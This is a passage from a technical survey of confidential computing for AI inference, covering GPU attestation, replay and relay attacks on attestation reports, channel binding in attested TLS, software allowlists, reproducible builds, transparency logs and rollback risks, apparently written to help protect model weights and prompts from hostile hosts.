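Another approach gives the processor and the GPU the same nonce. In the design that Yeluri and colleagues describe, Intel's attestation service issues a signed nonce, and client software in the guest passes it to the GPU. Intel's service verifies the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and issues one composite token containing both results, so applications need to make only one request. But a shared nonce shows only that both reports respond to the same challenge, and reports from two separate machines could do that. Linking the GPU to the processor still depends on trustworthy software in the guest.

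The processor's report matters more than the GPU's. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing confidential containers, calls the processor the trust anchor. The guest holds the weights before they reach the GPU, configures the GPU and has the keys for all communication with it. As Gu and colleagues point out, anyone who compromises the guest also defeats the GPU's protection, even if the GPU's report is flawless.

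### What the host could still see

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host. It read the GPU's 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values and 80.25% returned errors. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned errors. The remaining 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, still returned non-zero values.

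The host needs some registers to manage the card, so a few readable fields are not in themselves a flaw. But NVIDIA does not document most of these registers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exposed values are harmless. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why they must remain accessible.

They found clearer leaks in the messages between the driver and the GPU System Processor. The sender encrypts the contents of each message but leaves most of the metadata in plaintext, including sequence numbers, message sizes and the pointers to the next message to read or write. An attacker can use the size field to identify some types of command with high accuracy. The metadata is also easy to find because a table of addresses in shared memory begins with its own address, so an attacker can scan memory page by page until one begins with its own address.

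The host can change the pointers as well as read them. It cannot forge a command without the key, but Gu and colleagues warn that it might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They classify this as a possible partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the metadata too.

A host can also distinguish large transfers from small ones by timing the requests. The researchers recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the System Processor over the life of one guest. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times because the fixed overhead of each request took up most of the time, whereas transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

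Memory wiping also had a weakness. The driver signs the commands that erase GPU memory, so the host can read but not alter them. The signal that the erasure has finished is unprotected. The security processor that performs the erasure can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and the researchers could not determine why NVIDIA designed it this way.

These tests exposed information about the GPU's activity and some opportunities for interference, but none recovered weights or prompts. These weaknesses matter in a system designed to assume a hostile host, but they are much less serious than a leak of the model itself. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA.

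### What the closed code hides

Gu and colleagues could not verify the most important route for weights and prompts, which runs through CUDA. AI programs use this NVIDIA computing platform to control the GPU, and its runtime and main driver are closed-source. The researchers could see which encryption keys this software fetched, but not everything it did with them. They list the confidentiality and integrity of the CUDA path as unknown, and they say their account of how it protects weights is a reasoned guess.

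*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a later performance study, provides some indirect evidence that data crosses the bus encrypted. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB from a GPU to a guest and counted 17,505 calls to the guest's decryption library, covering 8.44 GiB. The library therefore decrypted at least as much data as the GPU sent, as one would expect if all of it had been encrypted in transit. The test does not show whether the software handles its keys correctly or leaves smaller structures exposed, and Asad and Grunseid say they did not audit security.

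The firmware inside the GPU is also closed source, so customers cannot inspect what it does, even when its hash matches NVIDIA's manifest. NVIDIA's materials differ on which internal processor produces the attestation report. A conference talk names the Foundation Security Processor, while patents name the SEC2 security processor. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

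### Several GPUs in one guest

Many models are too large for the 80 GB of memory on one H100, so their operators divide the work among several GPUs. These GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, often through chips called NVSwitches. Each GPU generation has protected these links differently.

| Setup | GPUs in one guest | Processor–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
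|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Hopper's first confidential computing software supported only one GPU per guest. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to a single guest. This mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. According to NVIDIA's announcement, its attestation covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches.

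A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, acknowledges that a physical attack could compromise data on these links. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can decode the traffic. That difficulty might deter a dishonest technician, but it should do little to reassure a model owner worried about the state-backed thieves considered in RAND's top security levels.

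Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption hardware in NVLink itself. *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another forum thread, describes it as working at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later, and a user in the same thread reported working systems with eight B200 GPUs and NVIDIA's 590 driver. By June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s with encrypted links. Confidential mode still blocked NVSwitch multicast, which sends the same data to several GPUs at once. According to NVIDIA, Apple's extension of Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud also uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode.

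Attestation of a single GPU works the same way on Blackwell as on Hopper, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* directs developers to the Hopper instructions. With eight GPUs, the verifier has to check every one, since a single GPU outside confidential mode could expose its share of the model. Intel (2026) documents a combined workflow for a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs, including multi-GPU attestation. NVIDIA says its remote service now verifies the GPU's report together with the measurements from an Intel or AMD processor.

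### Removing the staging buffer

Blackwell's hardware also supports direct access to a guest's private memory if the processor and any PCIe switch in between support it. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. A trusted component on the processor side first checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the guest. If the guest accepts the GPU, the hardware encrypts the PCIe link itself and allows the GPU to read and write the guest's private memory.

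Giving the GPU direct access to the guest's memory over a hardware-encrypted link would remove the extra copying and address a cause of the leaks on the H100. With a staging buffer, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide which data to encrypt, and Gu and colleagues warn that they may overlook some. The hardware-encrypted link protects both control messages and data, but the guest has to trust the GPU with access to its memory.

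Software support is still incomplete. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's 590 driver used only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. In Asad and Grunseid's tests in June 2026, which used a newer driver, data still went through staging buffers.

Each guest is also limited to eight GPUs. A model that needs more has to run across several guests, which must protect the traffic between them by other means. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, also has a confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, and VentureBeat reports that it extends encryption to an entire NVL72 rack. Gu and colleagues tested only a single H100 per guest, so their results provide no independent evidence about rack-scale encryption.

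## How does a verifier know that a report is fresh and comes from the server it is talking to?

The signature on an attestation report never expires. Suppose a provider's server runs approved software in September, and the provider saves one of the server's reports. In October, the provider installs a version that records every prompt. If it then sends customers the September report, they will find that the signature, certificates and measurements are still valid. Security engineers call reusing an old report in this way a replay attack.

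### Nonces, timestamps and epochs

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways for a verifier to detect an old report. The most direct is a nonce, a random number used once, which the verifier sends to the server and the guest includes in the report's caller-supplied data. If the verifier generates and sends the nonce at 12:00:00 and receives a report containing it by 12:00:02, the hardware must have signed the report within those two seconds. The verifier needs only its own clock to establish this. The exchange adds a round trip, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the answer arrives. Nonces also have to be unpredictable, since an attacker who could guess one could obtain a matching report in advance.

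A timestamp avoids the round trip. The attester includes the current time in its evidence, and the verifier accepts the evidence if it is less than, say, five minutes old. The parties need securely synchronized clocks, and the limit has to allow for the largest permitted difference between them. An attacker can still replay a report within those five minutes. Someone who can set the attester's clock forward can collect reports dated next week and use them then.

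The third method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor periodically broadcasts a new identifier to all participants, and attesters include the latest one in their evidence. One broadcast can serve thousands of servers without synchronized clocks, but the verifier can tell only that a report dates from the current epoch, or from the previous one if it allows for messages in transit. An attacker who can forge the broadcasts can keep everyone in the same epoch, so old reports never become stale. Authenticating the broadcasts prevents forgery, but Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot prevent delays. A verifier that receives the new identifier late may accept an old report from a server that an attacker has since compromised. The IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), a draft standard, defines formats for these identifiers.

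### When the report comes from another machine

A nonce shows that the hardware signed a report recently, but not that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection. Suppose a customer unknowingly connects to an impostor and sends it a nonce. The impostor forwards the nonce to an honest server, which returns a genuine, fresh report. The impostor passes the report to the customer. All the customer's checks succeed, so the customer sends the impostor the prompt.

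In this relay attack, the impostor can also forward the prompt to the honest server and return its answer, so the customer notices nothing unusual. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay and notes that an attacker can gain control of a service's credentials or network routing without breaking into its TEE. In a confidential AI service, the provider usually controls both already.

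*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports this problem in Meta's confidential AI service, which tied its evidence only to a nonce from the client. Meta's updated specification also ties the evidence to the server's public key.

### Tying the report to the connection

The remedy is channel binding, which ties a report to the encryption key of one connection. The guest creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE. It then fills the 64 bytes of caller-supplied data in its TDX or SEV-SNP report with this value:

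```
caller-supplied data = H(nonce || public key)
```

The hash function H can be SHA-512, whose output is exactly 64 bytes. If the customer verifies the report without outside help, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The customer sends a new nonce.
2. The guest hashes the nonce together with its public key and requests a report containing the hash.
3. The guest sends the customer its public key, the report and the manufacturer's certificates.
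4. The customer verifies the certificates, the signature and the measurements. The customer also computes the hash from the original nonce and the public key just received, and compares it with the value in the report.
5. The guest uses its private key to sign the messages that set up this connection, and the customer checks the signature with the public key.
6. The customer sends the prompt, encrypted for this connection.

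An impostor now fails whichever public key it sends. If it sends its own key, the key does not match the hash in the honest server's report. If it sends the honest server's key, it cannot produce the signature in step 5. Forwarding a signature from its own connection to the honest server does not help, because that signature covers different messages.

Leaving out any of the checks allows an attack:

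| Omitted check | Resulting attack |
|---|---|
| Certificates and report signature | The impostor writes a false report containing the approved measurements and its own key. |
| Measurements | The impostor runs its own program in a genuine TEE, and the program passes on every prompt. |
| Nonce | Someone who once stole a server's private key keeps using the old report on that key, even after the server's owner has fixed the flaw and changed the key. |
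| Public key in the hash | The impostor relays an honest server's report alongside its own key. |
| Signature on the connection | The impostor copies an honest server's public key and report, then sets up the connection with secrets of its own. |

In August 2026 Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, disclosed that its software could accept AMD reports whose caller-supplied data was empty or missing. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the flaw with a severity of 9.1 out of 10.

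The customer also depends on the approved program to choose the caller-supplied data properly. If the program requested a report on any 64 bytes the host gave it, the host could submit a hash of its own public key. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a key substitution attack, in which a genuine TEE attests to a key that it did not create or protect. The hardware signs the field without interpreting it, so the customer can rely only on the measurements for assurance that the program creates its own key and never exports it.

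### Attested TLS

Most secure internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). In TLS 1.3, the client and server each send the public half of a temporary key pair, called a key share. Each combines the other's key share with its own private half to compute the same secret. The server also sends a certificate for its name and signs the messages so far with the private key that matches the certificate. The two sides then derive the keys that encrypt application data.

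Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this process, and designs differ in when the server sends it. In Intel's RA-TLS, the guest puts a report on its public key into its certificate before any client connects. The guest can reuse the certificate for many connections, but the report cannot contain a nonce from any of those clients. Sardar (2025) therefore lists the lack of per-session freshness as a limitation of this approach.

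Other designs send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. The report can then include the client's nonce, and the client can reject the server before sending any data. The remaining designs finish an ordinary handshake first, then send the report over the encrypted connection. This takes another round trip, and the client's software has to hold back the prompt until it has verified the report.

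#### Diversion to another server

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led most of the formal analysis of these protocols. His group uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to violate a stated security goal. In May 2025, Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues reported in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* that an IETF draft, which sent evidence during the handshake, broke server authentication.

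*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that both RA-TLS and the IETF draft replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns what software the server runs, but not whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has compromised one such machine could use it against clients of all the others.

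A client can check the server's ordinary identity as well as its report, to prevent an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine that runs approved software. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a further check. The organization that runs the machines signs a certificate for each chip's ID, and the verifier compares that ID with the one in the attestation evidence. Sakurai thinks diversion matters only if an attacker can physically tamper with the other machine.

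#### Relay with a stolen key

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet then examined designs that send evidence during the handshake, assuming the diversion problem had been fixed. They modeled seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, including the combination of nonce and public key described above. All seven failed if the impostor had obtained the guest's private key. The impostor forwards the customer's nonce to the honest server, which returns a fresh report on its public key. The impostor then uses the stolen private key to sign its own handshake with the customer.

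A stronger binding uses the secrets from which the two sides derive the application-data keys. Those secrets depend on every handshake message up to the server's last one, so the server cannot include them in evidence that it sends earlier. After the handshake, both sides can derive a value from the secrets, and the guest can put that value in its report. An impostor who relays the report has one connection with the customer and another with the honest server. The two connections give different values, so the relay fails even if the impostor has a stolen key.

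Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and lists no known exploitation. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues give the vulnerability's severity as 7.5 out of 10 and want developers to move urgently to attestation after the handshake. Sakurai replies that a design binding the server's certificate fails only if a private key leaks. Sakurai considers only leaks caused by physical attacks, partly because a TEE does not promise to prevent bugs in the program running inside it.

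Keys can also be weak from the start. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. They do not claim that anyone has broken an attested TLS system this way, but software bugs do leak keys. If a report is bound only to the server's public key, anyone who steals the matching private key can intercept new connections for as long as the server uses that key pair. Binding the report to the session's secrets prevents this, which seems worth one more round trip for a long conversation or a model transfer.

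Their list of published advisories is weaker evidence against attestation during the handshake than its length suggests. The most severe entry, from the company Edgeless Systems, concerns a different problem, policies that fail to detect substituted container images. Sardar has also changed his view. In 2024 he preferred attestation during the handshake because it avoided the extra round trip and, he thought at the time, offered high security.

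TLSLatch, a system by Gu, Chen and colleagues, instead binds the report to the server's key share. It attests that the key share for the current connection originated inside the TEE, and the client's machine blocks outgoing data until this check succeeds. Because each connection uses a new key share, an attacker can't read the traffic with a stolen certificate key alone. The application, its TLS library and its certificates need no changes. An attacker with the certificate key could still succeed by controlling another TEE that the client's policy accepts, if they can also read the prompts that arrive there.

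#### The IETF's response

The diversion findings led the IETF to create the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, the group decided to adopt a document on use cases first and then compare protocols against it.

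The original draft was withdrawn in July 2026, but a successor still sends evidence during the handshake and adds later checks for long connections. A rival proposal, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), uses an existing TLS extension to attest after the handshake. Ritz and colleagues favor allowing both approaches, so that a client can reject a bad server immediately and check a good one again later. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that the earlier check only adds complexity for clients that need the later one. According to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* document list, the group had adopted only the use-cases document by late September.

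### Checking every request or carrying a result

A customer could demand new evidence with every prompt. This gives the most recent information, but each prompt is delayed while the hardware signs a report and a verifier checks it. If the verifier runs outside the customer's own software, it also has to be online each time.

The alternative is the passport model, in which the server shows many customers the same signed result. Suppose the verifier checks a report at 9:00 and issues a result that expires at 10:00. A customer who connects at 9:59 only needs to check the verifier's signature and the expiry time. But if someone discovers a serious flaw in the server's firmware at 9:10, customers may keep accepting the result for another 50 minutes unless they also check for revocations. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but increases the verifier's workload.

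An attestation result also needs protection against replay and relay. Birkholz and colleagues describe an exchange with two nonces. The verifier sends the first to obtain fresh evidence. The customer sends the second when the server presents the result, and the server signs this nonce to show that it is taking part now. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026), a draft on certificates, describes another option. The result includes the nonce from the evidence, so the relying party can check it directly.

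For channel binding, the verifier has to copy the binding from the evidence into the signed result. If the result records only that some server passed, it could have come from any server. Ritz and colleagues require a relying party that expects per-session freshness to reject a result unless it can confirm that the verifier tied the result to the current connection. A reusable result cannot meet that requirement because the verifier issued it before the connection existed. It can certify a server's public key, and the server can then authenticate each connection with the matching private key, but that private key could be stolen.

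*C8s* takes this approach for groups of servers. An attestation service, itself running in a TEE, checks each server and issues it a certificate. The service also signs a list of the servers' public keys, so clients that encrypt prompts to those keys can check an ordinary certificate chain instead of verifying evidence on every request. Clients also check a separate freshness beacon.

### A week after start-up

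A report shows what the hardware had measured, and which firmware the server was running, when the report was produced. If the operator later restarts the server with other software, updates the firmware or loads another container, the old report won't show the change.

A new report with a new nonce would reveal the different software and the firmware update, and the new container if the software already running measures it. But if the guest has not restarted, the launch measurement in the new report is still a week old. Birkholz and colleagues point out more generally that a nonce shows the evidence was generated recently, even though the values in it may be much older.

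Attesting again does not detect every compromise. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running inference server can change its behavior in memory without changing the launch measurement or extending a register, so the next report will show the same measurements as the last. Restarting the guest from its approved image removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but it does not fix the bug. If the guest also creates a new key pair at each start and never writes the private key to disk, a key stolen before the restart will not match any new report.

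A relying party should attest the server again after any event that could change the result, such as a server restart, a firmware update or a security notice that raises the minimum acceptable version. TLS allows a client to resume an earlier session with a shortened handshake, but Ritz and colleagues specify that the earlier attestation does not carry over to the resumed session. On connections that stay open for days, the relying party can set a maximum age for the evidence and, once that age is reached, stop sending prompts until a newer report passes verification.

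A failed check limits further exposure but cannot recover data already sent. For prompts, regular checks limit the loss to what the customer sent since the last successful check. A model owner usually sends the weights or their decryption key only once, so the check before that transfer matters most.

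## How does a verifier decide which software to accept?

A report can be fresh, correctly signed and tied to the right connection, and still describe a program that copies every prompt to disk. The verifier therefore needs rules for accepting reports, which Birkholz and colleagues call its appraisal policy. According to Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026), these rules normally depend on two outside parties: the chip manufacturer, which vouches for the hardware, and the software's developer, who supplies the reference values.

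### The checks in order

For an AMD server, Asad and colleagues describe checks that amount to the following sequence:

1. Certificates: The verifier starts from its own copy of AMD's root key and checks each certificate down to the chip's. It also downloads AMD's revocation list and rejects any certificate that appears there.
2. Signature: The verifier uses the public key in the chip's certificate to check the signature on the report. The chip ID and firmware version in the certificate must match those in the report.
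3. Firmware: The reported TCB version must meet the verifier's minimum.
4. Settings: Debugging must be off, and the request for the report must have come from the expected privilege level inside the guest.
5. Measurements: The launch digest and any later measurements must be on the allowlist.
6. Caller-supplied data: This field must contain the expected nonce and public key, or a hash of them.

The first four checks establish that the report came from genuine hardware with acceptable firmware and settings. Only the fifth covers the guest's software. A GPU needs its own version of these checks, which uses reference values from NVIDIA's signed manifests.

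AMD can revoke the certificate of a single leaked key, but a firmware flaw affects every machine that runs the same version, so the verifier has to raise the minimum version it accepts. Checking a machine against that minimum is easy to get wrong because AMD packs the component versions into a single 64-bit number, and the layout differs between processor families. A verifier has to unpack the number using the layout for that family and check every component.

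Asad and colleagues also suggest requiring a setting that stops the hypervisor from moving the guest's memory pages. Attackers have used such moves to infer data from patterns in the encrypted memory.

### Exact hashes or a trusted signer

The strictest allowlist contains exact hashes, so even a small change to the software requires a new entry, and one release can need several. For example, AMD's launch digest depends on the number of virtual processors, so a release that runs on three sizes of virtual machine has three digests. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a paper on a system for building software inside TEEs, therefore treats an entry as a set of measurements for one release, together with the platform and firmware level that the release requires. A relying party can then adopt a rule such as "version 8 or later".

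Containers need a separate check, because the guest often downloads them after the launch measurement is complete. In the Confidential Containers project, as Imamura describes it, the host puts the hash of a container policy into a field of the attestation report at launch. A program inside the guest checks the policy against that hash and starts only the containers that the policy permits. The verifier has to recognize the launch measurement, the hash of the policy and the container hashes listed in the policy. A dishonest host can supply a different policy, but that policy's hash will not match the one the verifier expects.

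A verifier can instead accept anything a named signer has signed. AMD's identity block makes this possible for whole virtual machines, because the report includes a hash of the key that authorized the launch. *C8s* offers both kinds of rule for containers. An operator can build a list of permitted hashes into the guest's measured configuration, but must rebuild the configuration whenever the list changes. Alternatively, the operator can build in a customer's public key, and the guest then runs any container that customer has signed. *C8s* makes the second method the default for platforms with many customers, so those customers can release new software without waiting for the platform.

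A signer rule is only as safe as the signing key. Someone who steals the key can sign a program that sends out the weights, and every relying party that trusts the signer will accept it. A government could do the same by ordering the key's owner to sign a special version. An allowlist of exact hashes would stop both, because the new program's hash is not on the list. Recovery is also harder under a signer rule, because relying parties that reject the stolen key also reject all the legitimate software it signed until the developer signs that software again with a new key.

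An allowlist of exact hashes protects against a stolen signing key only if someone independent of the key's owner reviews each new entry. In *C8s*, the operator signs the allowlist, so a thief with the operator's key could add a malicious hash, and a relying party that installs updates automatically would accept it.

### What gives a hash its meaning

Anyone with a copy of a program can calculate its hash and study how it behaves. Imamura notes that when the program is secret, the verifier can confirm only that a program with that hash is running, and has to trust the developer for everything else.

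To trust a hash, a party needs to know that the source code is safe and that the running program was built from it. An audit addresses the safety of the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving every party access to the source code of the program inside the TEE.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest making the program a generic loader that receives the model separately and contains no secrets of its own. The owner can then publish the program without revealing the model, and one audited version can serve many models.

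An audit of the source code does not show what is in the compiled program, so a build controlled by one party gives the others no assurance that the program matches the audited source. A model owner who compiles the program could add code that copies prompts, and a service provider who compiles it could add code that copies weights. Either could do this without changing the audited source, and so could an attacker who has broken into the build server.

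#### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build always produces a bit-for-bit identical program from the same source code and tools. One party publishes the program, and the others compile the source themselves and compare hashes. For a TEE, the builder often then packages the compiled program as a container and converts the container into an image that the TEE can load. Every step has to be reproducible, because a difference in any of them changes the measurement.

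Common causes of differences include timestamps, file paths from the builder's computer, and the order in which the computer lists files. Arko and Asad point out that using the same version of every tool does not solve the problem if one of them behaves unpredictably.

Few projects are reproducible. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE deployments in *They don't care about this*. For only 27 of them had the developers published both the source code and a reference measurement or program to compare a build with. The researchers tried to rebuild those 27 and reproduced the measurement for ten, three of which required unpublished information from the developers. Ten of the 12 SGX developers they interviewed said they did not prioritize or consider reproducibility.

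Most of the sample came from a list of open-source SGX projects, so the exact percentages may not apply to AI services in confidential virtual machines. But Wilde and colleagues found the same problems on TDX and SEV-SNP. They also note that a few skilled people can rebuild a program and publish the measurement, so not every user has to repeat the work.

If a build is not reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis tools, such as BinDiff, to check the published program against the source. This takes more judgment than comparing two hashes, because an analyst has to decide whether each remaining difference is harmless, and a back door may be only a few instructions long. The relying party could instead accept a program that a third party built and others have already checked, but it would then have to judge whether those checks were genuine.

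#### Attested builds and audits

Arko and Asad's system, Kettle, compiles software inside a confidential virtual machine so that builds don't have to be identical. It records the source version, dependencies, tools and resulting program in a document, then puts the document's hash in the caller-supplied data of an attestation report. A relying party can check the report instead of compiling the program again.

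The relying party now has to verify Kettle itself by recognizing the measurement of the virtual machine that did the build. Arko and Asad make that virtual machine's image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and calculate the measurement. The relying party also has to trust the TEE hardware used for the build. If the source contains a back door, Kettle will still compile it and record where it came from.

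Imamura extends the idea to developers who want to keep their source code secret. An auditing program inside a TEE examines the source and produces a signed report containing the audit results and a hash of the source. A second report, from a build inside a TEE, links that hash to the measurement of the finished program. The relying party learns the audit results without seeing the source. Imamura's audit prototype ran Bandit, which looks for security problems in Python code, inside an SGX enclave.

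A developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that relying parties specify the audit they require. The audit's value still depends on the tool used. An automated scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a mathematical proof that the code has a particular property.

### Making secret versions visible

A developer could publish an honest program for auditors and give one customer a different version, signed with the same key. If the customer relies on the signature, nobody else may see the second version's hash. A transparency log, a public record to which entries can only be added, makes this harder. The customer's software rejects any measurement that is not in the log, so the developer has to publish the second version's hash to use it.

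Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, the same structure of hashes that dm-verity uses for disks. In simplified form, a log with the entries a, b, c and d looks like this:

```
A = H(a)     B = H(b)     C = H(c)     D = H(d)
AB = H(A || B)            CD = H(C || D)
root4 = H(AB || CD)
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that c is in the log, the log's operator supplies D and AB. The customer's software computes C from c, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the root the operator has signed, c is in the log. The proof stays short as the log grows, and a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes per proof.

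A consistency proof shows that the log has kept all its old entries. Suppose the operator adds e and f:

```
EF = H(E || F)
root6 = H(root4 || EF)
```

A customer who saved root4 needs only EF to check that the new root extends the old one. If the operator had deleted or changed c, the first four entries would no longer produce root4, and the check would fail.

The operator could still keep two logs, each consistent with its own past, and show one to the target and the other to everyone else. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) call this a split view. Readers can detect it by comparing the roots they receive, or they can rely on independent witnesses to do so.

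Running the log inside a TEE does not by itself prevent a split view, because an operator can start two genuine copies of the same approved log program. Shiina and colleagues encountered this problem in a system that logs an AI service's disclosures of users' data. Their solution is for each log to generate its own key pair inside its TEE. The AI service reports the public key of the log it writes to, and users check that the log they read has the same key.

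Transparency logs make a secret version detectable, but they do not stop a customer's software from accepting it. The customer may have sent many prompts before anyone notices the extra entry, and nobody is obliged to check the log. A monitor can see only a hash unless the developer has also published the program or a reproducible build, so a developer who releases closed software every week could pass off a special version as a routine release. Shiina and colleagues' assumption that a provider will avoid misconduct users could detect, because it would damage trust in the service, is reasonable only if somebody regularly checks the log.

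Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute in a log of this kind. By contrast, the verification service in *C8s* shows only the current allowlist and the previous one. An operator could add a malicious hash, remove it in the next update, and erase it from view with another. *C8s* leaves a complete history for future work.

### Updating the software

A provider with a hundred servers cannot replace the software on all of them at the same moment, so the allowlist has to accept two versions for a time. An update from version 7 to version 8 might proceed as follows:

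| Stage | Version on the servers | Versions on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 7 | 7 |
| Auditors have checked version 8 | 7 | 7 and 8 |
| Servers restart in groups | 7 and 8 | 7 and 8 |
| The last server has restarted | 8 | 7 and 8 |
| The relying party withdraws version 7 | 8 | 8 |

If servers restart into version 8 before relying parties have added it to their accepted versions, those parties will reject the servers. If relying parties remove version 7 too early, they will reject the servers that still run it. After a serious flaw is found in version 7, a relying party may prefer an outage to further exposure.

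Removing a hash from the allowlist may not take effect immediately. *C8s* has no separate way to revoke the certificate that a server receives after passing attestation. A server running software whose hash was removed therefore keeps its access until the certificate expires and the server has to pass attestation again to renew it. Customers who store their own copy of the allowlist also have to update it.

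Firmware updates follow the same order. The provider updates all its machines, and relying parties then raise the minimum version they accept. If they wait too long, an attacker can keep using the old firmware.

### Bringing back a retired version

Leaving version 7 on the allowlist after the last server has been updated may seem harmless. But the host can still start it. Suppose version 7 has a bug that lets a malicious network message take control of the program, and version 8 fixes it. An attacker who controls the host could proceed as follows:

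1. The attacker starts an old copy of version 7 on a genuine, fully updated processor.
2. Version 7 asks the model owner's key service for the key to the encrypted weights.
3. The key service sends a new nonce and receives a new, correctly signed report.
4. The key service finds version 7 on its allowlist and releases the key.
5. The attacker uses the bug to take over the program and read the key.

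Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and say its effect could be devastating. Nonces and channel binding do not prevent it, because the report is new and comes from the environment that receives the key. The model owner has to remove version 7 from the key service's rules before an attacker can use it, because removing it afterwards does not recover a stolen key.

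Rules that accept any software signed by a trusted key are especially vulnerable to attackers running old versions with known bugs, because the signatures on those versions remain valid. AMD's identity block can include a security version number for the guest's software, which appears in the attestation report. The developer can raise the number after fixing a serious bug, and relying parties can then reject anything lower. This does not help if an attacker has stolen the signing key, since the attacker can sign an identity block with any version number.

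An attacker can also present an old allowlist to get software accepted after it has been removed from the current list, because the old list's signature is still valid. A relying party should therefore reject lists that have expired or are older than one it has already seen.

Firmware presents the same danger. Asad and colleagues warn that the hypervisor may roll it back to any older version that AMD's committed version still permits. The verifier may therefore need to require a higher minimum version than the platform does.

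### Choosing who runs the verifier

The relying party can run all these checks or accept another organization's result. Each arrangement adds different parties to those it must trust:

| Who runs the verifier | Additional trust required |
|---|---|
| The relying party | None beyond the hardware, the verification software and the sources of reference values |
| The cloud provider | The company that the TEE is supposed to keep out |
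| The chip manufacturer | Its online service, as well as its hardware |
| An independent company | That company's honesty and security |
| The AI service's operator, inside a TEE | The verifier program and whoever controls its allowlist |

A relying party has the most control when it runs the verifier itself. Arko and Asad verify a build by checking one hardware signature and comparing a few hashes, all on the user's own computer. Keeping the allowlist, revocation data and firmware minimums up to date is harder. A model owner with a few approved programs can probably manage this, but most chatbot users will depend on the developer of their client software to do it.

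The chip manufacturer is a more natural choice than the cloud provider for checking the hardware. But the manufacturer does not normally know whether a customer's application is safe, so someone else still has to supply the reference values for the application. With an independent verifier, neither the manufacturer nor the cloud provider makes the decision. For valuable weights, the owner could require two verifiers to agree, so that neither could approve a server alone.

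*C8s* has the operator run the verifier inside a TEE. The operator attests the verifier manually when setting up the system, and the verifier then checks the other components automatically. An outside customer who relies on the operator's manual attestation still has to trust the operator. A customer who attests the verifier directly can also check which allowlist it is using. *C8s* warns that an attacker who steals the verifier's signing key can issue certificates to servers that never passed attestation. The key does not let the attacker decrypt past traffic.

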